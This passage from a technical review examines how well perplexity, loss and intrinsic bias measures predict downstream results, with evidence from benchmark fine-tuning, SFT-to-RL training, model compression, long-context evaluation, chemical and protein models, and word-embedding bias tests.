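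To remove this advantage, they fine-tuned every model on a benchmark's own training examples before testing it. They used 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They trained each model for up to five passes over the examples at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. To save memory, they trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged.

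Fine-tuning raised the average Kendall's tau between the rankings from two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 76 per cent of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88 per cent afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, a weaker form of preparation, raised tau to 0.61. An earlier version of the study, by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), used a single learning rate and found a similar increase, from 0.51 to 0.74, so the result does not depend on careful tuning.

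Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models by bits per byte on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025 and so newer than the models. The table shows how well these rankings agreed with the benchmark rankings. For the second row, they fine-tuned the models on other documents from the same source before measuring bits per byte.

| Bits per byte | Benchmark scores | Models | Average Kendall's tau |
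|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning | Base and instruction-tuned | 0.48 |
| After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Base and instruction-tuned | 0.74 |
| Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Base only | 0.78 |
| Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Instruction-tuned only | 0.51 |

The third row shows the prediction a developer needs when choosing a base model. A tau of 0.78 means that 89 per cent of pairs are in the right order, compared with 33 to 38 per cent for the perplexity measure in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues.

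The prediction was much weaker for instruction-tuned models, which their developers had already fine-tuned to follow requests. Instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores but make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a higher loss may reflect the tuning rather than a weaker base model. This may also help explain why Patel and colleagues found that loss on web text poorly predicted the ranking of reasoning models.

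These comparisons leave out the Gemma models because of a measurement fault. Gemma models need a special token at the start of every input, but the testing software split long documents into pieces and did not add the token to each one. As a result, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 4.78 bits per byte on Wikipedia, much worse than the 1.07 scored by a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

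Preparing every model equally before a test can be difficult, because many newer benchmarks have no training examples and some companies do not let outsiders fine-tune their models easily. The resulting scores also measure something different from those of an ordinary test. Someone who intends to use a model without further training needs to know its score as released, including any advantage from its earlier preparation.

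### How much the range of models explains

The two studies compared very different sets of models. Zeng and colleagues used models of one size that all started from the same billion-parameter model. Among Zhang and colleagues' models with published training details, pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 5,700. A wide range of models also strengthened the correlation Huang and colleagues found between loss and benchmark scores.

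Statisticians call the opposite effect, a weaker correlation in a narrower group, range restriction. Suppose that loss has a correlation of size $r$ with results across a wide range of models. In a narrower group, let $u$ be the standard deviation of loss divided by its value in the wide range. If the relation is linear, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line in both groups, the correlation in the narrow group is

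$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and a group one fifth as spread out, $r'$ is 0.38. If both quantities are normally distributed, the share of pairs that loss ranks correctly falls from 86 to 62 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that range matters. When they compared only models of similar size, benchmarks agreed less, even after equal preparation.

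| Parameters | Kendall's tau between benchmarks, as released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

After fine-tuning, benchmark rankings also agreed more within the family whose pretraining compute varied more. Tau was 0.88 for the Pythia models, whose compute varies about 170-fold, and 0.30 for the Yi models, whose compute varies less than twofold. A single underlying factor accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in fine-tuned scores across all models, and it rose with pretraining compute. Much of the agreement among the rankings therefore seems to come from differences in scale. But these figures measure only agreement among benchmarks, and agreement between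 perplexity and benchmarks could fall by more or less within a size group.

Range restriction cannot explain the whole conflict. As the range narrows, $r'$ approaches zero and the share of correctly ordered pairs falls towards 50 per cent, but not below it. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, perplexity ordered only 33 to 38 per cent of pairs correctly. Range restriction also implies that perplexity should be more accurate on pairs with very different results, since these are easier to tell apart. Zeng and colleagues found that its accuracy fell as the difference grew.

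The relation between perplexity and results must therefore have been reversed within their set of models. The two findings are compatible if extra scale lowers perplexity and improves adapted performance, while some other training changes raise both. Scale has the dominant effect in a varied collection of released models, but the other changes do when size is fixed.

This supports using perplexity to eliminate clearly weaker base models from a wide field, but not to choose between training recipes for a model of fixed size. The figure of 33 to 38 per cent depends on which settings Zeng and colleagues varied, so it is not a general estimate for models of equal size. Thirty-five of their 50 models came from the grid of objectives and learning rates, where the reversal was strong. Finding out how often the problem arises in practice would require comparing perplexity with fine-tuned results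 among independently developed base models of the same size.

### Weight decay and the capacity to adapt

A change to a single pretraining setting can lower the loss and still make the adapted model worse. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, by Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), demonstrates this with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. After the usual update has turned the parameters $\theta_t$ into $\theta'_t$, the optimiser also subtracts a small fraction of their old values:

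$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \gamma\lambda\,\theta_t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which developers commonly set to 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0004, this shrinks each parameter by 0.004 per cent per step. Han and colleagues pretrained models with different values of $\lambda$, keeping the other settings fixed, and then fine-tuned them on six collections of worked solutions in subjects such as mathematics and medicine.

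| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest loss | Weight decay with the best fine-tuned results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the weight decay that minimised the loss was lower than the one that gave the best fine-tuned results. Han and colleagues tested only three values for the largest model, so the agreement in that row is weak evidence that the difference disappears in larger models.

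The last row is an example of overtraining, in which a developer trains a model on far more tokens than the roughly 20 per parameter that make the best use of training compute. The model's loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but the two versions with higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Average accuracy on five common-sense and science benchmarks before fine-tuning was also highest for the version that did worst afterwards. It was 61 per cent with a weight decay of 0.1, 60 per cent with 0.3 and 56 per cent with 1.0.

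Because only weight decay varied, the experiments are good evidence that it caused the difference. Higher weight decay still helped when Han and colleagues changed the pretraining learning rate or the fine-tuning settings. The mechanism is less certain. With more weight decay, a simple linear classifier could more easily identify the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's internal features, and models with this property tended to do better after fine-tuning. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that models can have equally low losses but features of different quality. However, weight decay also reduced overfitting and simplified the model's attention matrices, which control how it combines information from different positions in a text, so the experiments cannot isolate which change helped.

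Despite the exceptions, models with lower loss tended to perform better after fine-tuning in these experiments. Very high weight decay worsened both loss and fine-tuned performance, so accepting a higher loss does not by itself improve adaptation. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues caution that the benefit of a lower loss may outweigh the reduced adaptability in very large models or after much longer training. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

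### From supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

Developers of reasoning models usually add reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. In this second stage, the model writes its own answers to problems, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Separate teams often handle the two stages, so the first team may pass on whichever model scores highest. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether this choice gives the best final model.

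They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral NeMo and Qwen3 families, using more than a million hours of processor time. In some experiments they took the supervised examples from one source and varied how many they used, the learning rate or the number of epochs (passes through the examples). In others they kept the training procedure fixed and changed the examples. They measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning, repeating the tests up to 256 times to reduce noise.

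Training repeatedly on the same examples often raised the score after supervised training (the supervised score) without improving the score after reinforcement learning (the final score). For Mistral NeMo, the supervised score kept rising for up to four epochs, but the final score stopped improving after two. In another comparison, eight epochs gave a better supervised score than two but a worse final score. With Qwen3, supervised training substantially raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the final score, which was highest when the supervised stage was skipped.

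The choice of training examples could also make scores during supervised fine-tuning misleading. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved faster at this stage than models trained on a random selection, but scored lower after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but gains less of the reasoning it needs later. This matters in practice because many methods for selecting training examples favour simple or similar ones.

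Scores after supervised fine-tuning still partly predicted scores after reinforcement learning. In a set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, a linear fit on the supervised score explained 43 per cent of the variation ($R^2$) in the final score, a correlation of about 0.66. If the scores are normally distributed, choosing the one with the higher supervised score from two models would give the better final model about 73 per cent of the time. That may be good enough to discard the weakest candidates, but it is a poor basis for small adjustments to the training procedure.

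### Two better predictors

Kang and colleagues propose two measures that a developer can take before starting reinforcement learning. The first is held-out loss, the model's loss on worked solutions that it did not see during supervised fine-tuning. When a model trains repeatedly on the same examples, its benchmark score may keep rising even as its held-out loss starts to rise, which is a sign of overfitting. Models with a higher held-out loss tended to gain less from reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues recommend discarding any candidate that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another. The rule does not decide between two models when the one with the higher score also has the higher loss.

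Loss is more useful here than in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, probably because the comparison is more controlled. The held-out solutions match the training examples, and the models differ mainly in how far they have overfitted. Loss on general text can change for many more reasons, some of which have little to do with the task.

The second measure is pass@N with many samples. Kang and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, all the scores are equal, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The theory of coverage gives a similar reason to want correct answers to have a reasonable probability before reinforcement learning begins.

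Suppose that one model always solves the same 40 per cent of problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 40 per cent. Another model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem on each attempt, so its pass@1 is 30 per cent but its pass@64 is almost 100 per cent. GRPO cannot improve the first model, despite its higher pass@1, because the model's answers to any one problem are either all correct or all wrong. The second model gives a mix of correct and wrong answers to almost every problem, and reinforcement learning can make the correct ones more common.

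Compared with predictions from the score before reinforcement learning, the two new measures raised both $R^2$ and Spearman's rank correlation by up to 0.5, which doubled them in the best cases, though the gain varied between experiments. Measuring pass@N requires many answers per problem, but sampling them takes much less compute than a full reinforcement learning run for every candidate. The evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. It is less clear how to apply pass@N to tasks such as giving advice, where no program can reliably check the answers.

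## Compressed models, long inputs and models of molecules

Developers often compress an adapted model before release so that it costs less to run. They may quantise it, which means storing each weight (parameter) in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, or prune it, which means setting some weights to zero. They usually check the result by comparing perplexity before and after. Compression can leave perplexity unchanged and still change many of the model's answers. This can happen even though the two models seem ideally suited to comparison by perplexity, since they have the same tokeniser and training data and evaluators can test them on the same text. Loss can be similarly misleading for long inputs and for models of molecules.

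### Perplexity as a check on compression

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) pruned and quantised Vicuna, a family of chat models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, in *Compressing LLMs*. Perplexity changed little until pruning had removed about half of the weights, but the models failed on factual questions much earlier. Jaiswal and colleagues accepted a compressed model if it lost no more than 5 per cent of the original's performance. Several pruning methods met this standard with 20 to 25 per cent of the weights removed, but none did at 30 to 35 per cent. Quantisation generally did less damage, although even 8-bit models lost 8 to 10 per cent on the factual questions.

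The pruned models still wrote fluent, coherent text. When the prompt included documents containing the answer, they performed well even with half of their weights removed. Pruning therefore seems to have damaged the recall of stored facts more than the ability to read and write, and few tokens in ordinary text depend on recalling a particular fact.

### Answers that flip

Compression can also change many of a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right after compression. In their main comparison, six quantisation methods changed accuracy on seven benchmarks by at most 2 points, yet up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped. Only one method, which stored weights in 8 bits but calculated in 16, caused almost no flips.

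Compression corrects about as many answers as it spoils because models are usually less certain when they are wrong. The gap in probability between their first and second choices is smaller, so a small disturbance is enough to change the answer. When Dutta and colleagues quantised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to 4 bits, 5 per cent of its right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13 per cent of its wrong ones.

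Suppose a model with these rates originally answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It loses 30 right answers and changes 52 wrong ones. If a third of those 52 become right, as chance would suggest with four options, accuracy falls by 1.3 points. The share is usually higher, because the right answer is often the model's second choice. If half become right, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, even though 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

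Perplexity can stay the same for a similar reason, since a lower probability for one token can offset a higher probability for another. Suppose only two words can follow a certain phrase, and the first occurs 55 per cent of the time. The original model gives each word a probability of 0.5, and the compressed model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both models have an average loss of 0.693 nats.

The KL divergence between the two models does reflect the change, and in this example it is 0.02 nats. It compares the models' probabilities for every possible next token, and because it is never negative, differences at one position cannot cancel those at another. An evaluator can calculate it exactly because the original model supplies the reference probabilities. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between KL divergence and the share of flips on MMLU.

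A flip is evidence of a change that may or may not matter to users. To look for visible effects, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade 80 two-part conversations out of ten. The six quantised versions of the largest Llama 2 model scored 0.2 to 0.6 points below the original. Some smaller models scored higher after quantisation, probably because GPT-4's grades are noisy, so the smallest drops may be noise too.

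### How many questions a comparison needs

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) later found the same pattern in a much larger collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median share of questions that flipped was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

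Singh also compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, made with the quantisation methods GPTQ and AWQ. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, the GPTQ version scored 74.3 per cent and the AWQ version 73.7 per cent. The GPTQ version alone solved 9.1 per cent of the problems, and the AWQ version alone solved 8.5 per cent. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Changing this sample was enough to reverse the ranking of the methods in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

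If two models have equal accuracy, the number of questions needed to show that they differ by less than a margin $m$ is approximately

$$n = \frac{6.18\,p_d}{m^2}$$

where $p_d$ is the share of questions that only one of the models answers correctly. The constant gives an 80 per cent chance of passing the test at the usual 5 per cent error rate. For the two Qwen versions, $p_d$ is 0.177, so a margin of 2 points requires 2,730 problems, almost three times as many as Singh used. MMLU typically needs 2,164 questions and the harder GPQA only 749, because compression flips fewer answers on GPQA. If the true accuracies differ, the test needs more questions still.

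Some answers change even without compression, because changing the batch size alters the rounding of intermediate results. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) therefore reruns the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and question orders to estimate how many answers change from this alone. The scoring method must also stay the same. Singh raised one uncompressed model's GSM8K score from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from its output.

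### Why perplexity misses distant text

Many developers have cited low perplexity on long documents as evidence that a model can handle very long inputs. However, most words in a long document are predictable from grammar, common phrases and the current paragraph. A name or figure last mentioned fifty pages earlier is an exception. If one token in 100 depends on distant text, and a model's loss on these tokens is 3 nats higher than another's, the difference adds only 0.03 nats to its average loss. Slightly better prediction of the other 99 tokens would outweigh it.

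*Giraffe* (2023) describes an early case in which some models became much worse at retrieving facts from their inputs as the inputs grew longer, but their perplexity hardly reflected the decline. Perplexity also ranked the models differently from the retrieval tests. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* likewise concludes that perplexity may measure only how well a model uses local information.

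*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation on the task of finding a number in a long list, with prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. Perplexity on the number's tokens closely followed accuracy, but perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to it.

Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues use a strong evaluator model to find the tokens that depend on distant text. It predicts each token $x_t$ twice, once from the whole preceding text and once from only about the last 4,096 tokens. If $p_0$ is the evaluator's probability, the gain from the longer text is

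$$\Delta_t = \ln p_0(x_t \mid \text{full text}) - \ln p_0(x_t \mid \text{recent text})$$

The method keeps a token if $\Delta_t > 2$ and $\ln p_0(x_t \mid \text{full text}) > -2$. The full text must therefore make the token at least 7.4 times as likely, and give it a probability above 13.5 per cent. The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full text. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the set $S$ of remaining tokens:

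$$\text{LongPPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Fang and colleagues calculated both kinds of perplexity for various models on 50 government reports and compared them with the models' scores on three long-input benchmarks. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1 with those scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
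| LongPPL, 72-billion-parameter evaluator | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL, 8-billion-parameter evaluator | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.90 |

The evaluator that selects tokens for LongPPL can be small, but it must use long texts well. LongPPL did not work when each model selected its own tokens. The measure also excludes any token that the evaluator fails to predict, so it may miss abilities that only a stronger model has.

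The score can depend on very few tokens. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reproduces the method and selects 3,920 tokens from 49 documents of up to 32,768 tokens each, an average of 80 per document. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) omits texts with fewer than ten selected tokens because their scores were often unstable.

Distant text may help a little with predicting many tokens and be essential for a few. In almost all of the tests in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), doubling the length of the available text improved the prediction of more than 40 per cent of tokens. This seems to contradict the idea that few tokens need distant text, but the figure includes improvements of any size, while Fang and colleagues count only large ones.

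### Later tests on long inputs

Ordinary perplexity can predict results on long-input tasks when the models are similar enough. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applied different methods of extending the input of one Llama 2 model from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with the same training data for each method that required training. For models fine-tuned with full attention, in which every token can draw on all earlier ones, perplexity correlated strongly with results on long-input tasks. The correlation was less reliable for methods that save computation by skipping parts of the text. All the models began with the same ability to predict local text, so differences in perplexity probably reflected the extension method more directly.

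The correlation disappeared when Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, varied the architecture before pretraining. They trained 26 models with about 7 billion parameters on the same data and extended them to longer inputs in the same way. Scores on the long-input benchmark HELMET ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Pretraining loss explained 29 per cent of the variation in these scores, and loss during the extension stage explained only 6 per cent. Scores on a short version of HELMET, which most of the models could attempt before extension, explained 32 per cent. LongPPL, in contrast, correlated closely with HELMET and RULER.

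The number of potentially harmful design choices in a model was a better predictor than any of these short-input measures, explaining 67 per cent of the variation. One such choice was to let most layers use only the latest 4,096 tokens, which barely affects the prediction of ordinary text but restricts the use of distant text. Long inputs are therefore an important exception to Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that architecture hardly changed the relation between loss and task loss when the training data stayed the same.

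LongPPL may also help developers decide how long to continue training on long documents. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, fitted a scaling law for the logarithm of LongPPL, with separate terms for model size, ordinary training tokens and long-document tokens. Its forecasts for models larger than those used to fit it were off by less than 2 per cent on average. A 1.2-billion-parameter model's LongPPL fell and its RULER score rose as it trained on up to 100 billion long-document tokens. Versions fine-tuned from its later checkpoints also tended to do better on search and tool-use tasks. This evidence comes from one training run, in which many abilities improve together, so it gives weaker support for using LongPPL to choose between different models.

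LongPPL's advantage over ordinary perplexity does not extend to short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 for ordinary perplexity and about 0.6 for LongPPL when they are used to rank methods of step-by-step reasoning.

### Chemical language models

Chemists write molecules as strings of characters in a notation called SMILES, in which ethanol is CCO. A chemical language model learns to fill in missing parts of such strings, and researchers then adapt it to predict properties such as toxicity. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested whether a lower loss led to better predictions on 36 tasks. They adapted each model both by fine-tuning all of it and by training only a linear predictor on its frozen features. Loss fell whenever they increased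 model size, data or training time, but task results did not always improve.

| What increased | Models compared | Results on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 models, 0.06 to 204 million parameters | Usually improved |
| Training data | 5 datasets, 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens | Usually improved up to 2.7 billion tokens, then levelled off or worsened |
| Training time | 17 checkpoints from four passes over the data | Fine-tuned models levelled off early; linear predictors tended to worsen |

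In the training-time experiment, results peaked before the end of the first pass over the data. With linear predictors, checkpoints with lower loss tended to do worse on 26 of the 36 tasks. The loss also fell on the molecules in the tasks, so the model's unfamiliarity with those molecules does not easily explain the worse results.

These 26 results are not independent, since they come from the same checkpoints and two thirds of the tasks concern quantum chemistry. The data and training-time experiments also used a model with only 4.9 million parameters, and a larger one might have kept improving with more data or training. Still, the results are clear evidence against choosing a checkpoint by loss alone. Flatness was no more reliable. The measure of it improved steadily even as task results stagnated, although Liu and colleagues had found that flatness predicted downstream performance well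 for artificial text. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing candidate checkpoints on a small set of examples from the intended task.

### Protein models and mutations

Protein language models learn to predict the amino acids in a protein's sequence. Biologists also use them to estimate whether a mutation will harm the protein, by comparing the probabilities of the new and original amino acids:

$$\text{score} = \ln p(\text{mutant}) - \ln p(\text{original})$$

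A score near zero suggests that a mutation is harmless, and a strongly negative score suggests that it is harmful. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared such scores from six ESM2 models, with 8 million to 15 billion parameters, with the results of 154 laboratory experiments that measured the effects of mutations. Larger models predicted the original sequences better, but the model with 650 million parameters predicted the effects of mutations better than those with 3 and 15 billion.

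An extreme example shows why. If a model gives all 20 amino acids the same probability, every mutation scores zero. If it gives the original a probability of 0.999 and divides the rest equally, every mutation scores about −9.9. The second model has a far lower loss on the original protein, but neither can distinguish harmful mutations from harmless ones. On PTEN, a protein in which about 20 per cent of mutations are harmful, the smallest ESM2 model gave most mutations scores near zero, and the largest gave most mutations strongly negative scores. Both models' scores had rank correlations below 0.3 with the measured effects on cell growth, compared with 0.55 for a model with 150 million parameters.

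Across all the experiments, predictions were best when the loss on the original protein was about 1.2 nats per amino acid, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.3. Near this loss, ESM2 models of all sizes did about equally well. A biologist could therefore choose the model with a moderate loss on each protein, rather than the lowest. But the loss depends partly on chance. Among five models that differed only in their random seed, it varied by more than 0.5 nats for about a tenth of the proteins.

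*Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* also reports that performance peaks at 650 million parameters, based on experiments on 94 human proteins from the same public collection. Storing the weights in 4 bits made the smallest models' predictions slightly worse and had little effect on the larger models. But this test used correlations over many mutations, which can stay the same even if the scores of individual mutations change.

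## Bias measured inside a model and bias in its applications

Evaluators also use measurements inside a model to predict whether its applications will treat groups of people unequally. This practice began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector), so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Researchers used to check embeddings with word-similarity tests, which compare the similarity of the vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. In *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues argued against relying on these tests, citing two 2015 studies that found no strong correlation between the tests and results on tasks such as text classification and parsing.

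In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016) trained nine sets of embeddings that differed only in how many neighbouring words the algorithm considered. For six of eight similarity tests, the ranking of the nine sets correlated negatively with their ranking on all three tasks, which included labelling parts of speech and finding names. Considering many neighbours gives similar vectors to words on the same topic. This raises scores on most of the tests, but the tasks depended more on grammatical function. The exception was SimLex-999, whose ratings separate words with similar meanings from words that merely occur together, and whose correlations with the tasks were between 0.85 and 1.00. The dispute about bias measures is also about whether the test and the task depend on the same property.

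### The Word Embedding Association Test

The most common intrinsic measure of bias in embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017) to show that embeddings trained on web text reproduce biases that psychologists had measured in people.

The test uses two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. In one version, the targets are words for mathematics and for the arts, and the attributes are male and female words. The association of a target word $w$ is its average similarity to the words in $A$ minus its average similarity to the words in $B$:

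$$s(w, A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w, a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w, b)$$

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

Suppose two mathematics words have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and two arts words have −0.02 and −0.06. The means differ by 0.12 and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.063, so $d$ is 1.9, close to its maximum of 2. Halving all four associations would leave $d$ unchanged, because the difference in means and the standard deviation would both halve. The effect size therefore measures how clearly the associations separate the two sets of words, so it can be large even if every association is weak.

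### Gaps in error rates

Measuring extrinsic bias requires a working application. Evaluators run it on examples concerning different groups and compare the errors. For a classifier, two common measures are the gap in recall (the share of true cases that it finds) and the gap in precision (the share of its positive decisions that are right):

$$\Delta_{\text{recall}} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=g_1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=g_2)$$

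$$\Delta_{\text{precision}} = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=g_1) - P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=g_2)$$

Here $Y$ is the true label, $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's decision, and $G$ is the group.

Suppose a hate-speech detector flags 120 tweets aimed at men, of which 90 are hateful, and misses 10 hateful ones. It also flags 100 tweets aimed at women, of which 80 are hateful, and misses 20. Recall is 90 per cent for men and 80 per cent for women, so the detector catches a larger share of the hateful tweets aimed at men. Precision is 75 per cent for men and 80 per cent for women, so a larger share of the flagged tweets aimed at men are not hateful. Which group is worse off depends on whether missed abuse or wrongful censorship matters more.

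Another common task is coreference resolution, in which a program works out whom a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias dataset contains pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. In one pair, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" has too many clients. The bias score is the program's performance on sentences that fit gender stereotypes about occupations minus its performance on those that contradict them.

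### No reliable correlation

Much research on reducing bias assumed that lowering a score such as WEAT would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it on hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, then used them for coreference resolution in English and hate-speech detection in English and Spanish.

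They raised and lowered the bias of the embeddings in two ways to get a range of bias levels. One method removed some stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text. The other adjusted the word vectors after training, for example by moving "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together. After each change, they recalculated the WEAT score, retrained the application and measured its gaps in precision and recall.

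No correlation held across all the conditions. The clearest positive result was for coreference, where word2vec embeddings showed a moderate correlation and fastText embeddings showed none. For English hate speech, WEAT appeared unrelated to the gap in recall overall, but the correlation was moderately positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and moderately negative when they had changed the training text. In Spanish, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants showed a positive correlation overall.

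The choice of embedding algorithm could reverse an application's bias. Before any changes to the embeddings, the English hate-speech detector's precision with fastText was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women. With word2vec, trained on the same kind of text, its precision was 4 points lower for tweets aimed at men.

### Using the same words

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two kinds of measure had given conflicting results because they concerned different biases. The standard WEAT word lists test whether mathematics is closer to male words than the arts are, whereas WinoBias concerns occupations. Katô and Miyao therefore took the words for WEAT from the data used to test each application. For coreference, the targets were stereotypically male and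 female occupations, and the attributes were "he", "him", "she" and "her". They also repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of the embeddings and added a test of racial bias in hate-speech detection.

For both embedding algorithms, the table gives the range of Spearman correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines the two.

| Bias in the application | WEAT with words from the test data | WEAT with standard lists |
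|---|---|---|
| Gender, coreference | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Gender, hate speech | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Race, hate speech | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The coreference result shows that an intrinsic measure can closely follow bias in an application, but Katô and Miyao varied more than the test words. They also used an expanded version of each word list to alter the embeddings. In the matched condition, they moved occupations directly towards or away from gendered words, which is likely to affect both WEAT and WinoBias. With the standard lists, they mostly moved words about careers, families, science and the arts, so there is less reason to expect a change in how a coreference program handles the word "physician". The high correlations are therefore good evidence that both measures respond to the same change, but weaker evidence that WEAT could rank embeddings from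 independent developers.

Embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1 on WinoBias, so a zero score does not show that an application is unbiased, even when the correlation is high. Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT in place of testing the application.

Matching the words made little difference in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word does not necessarily make a tweet hateful. WEAT measures associations between individual words. Resolving a pronoun in WinoBias depends on much the same associations, but judging whether a tweet is hateful depends on how its words combine.

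The hate-speech correlations may still contain a weak signal. If the embeddings associate one group with hateful words, the detector should flag more tweets about that group, which raises recall and lowers precision for that group. With the matched words, all eight correlations for precision and recall had the expected sign, but only one was statistically significant by itself, and the eight are not independent. The F1 score combines these opposing effects, so a low correlation with it is unsurprising.

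### The same groups and the same harm

In language models, a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, so an intrinsic score also depends on the sentences the evaluator chooses. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) measured gender bias in random selections of occupations, using short template sentences meant to carry no meaning of their own. Scores from "There is the …" and "The … is there", which contain the same words in a different order, had a slightly negative correlation. Scores were more stable when the researchers used the word's own vector instead of one for the whole sentence.

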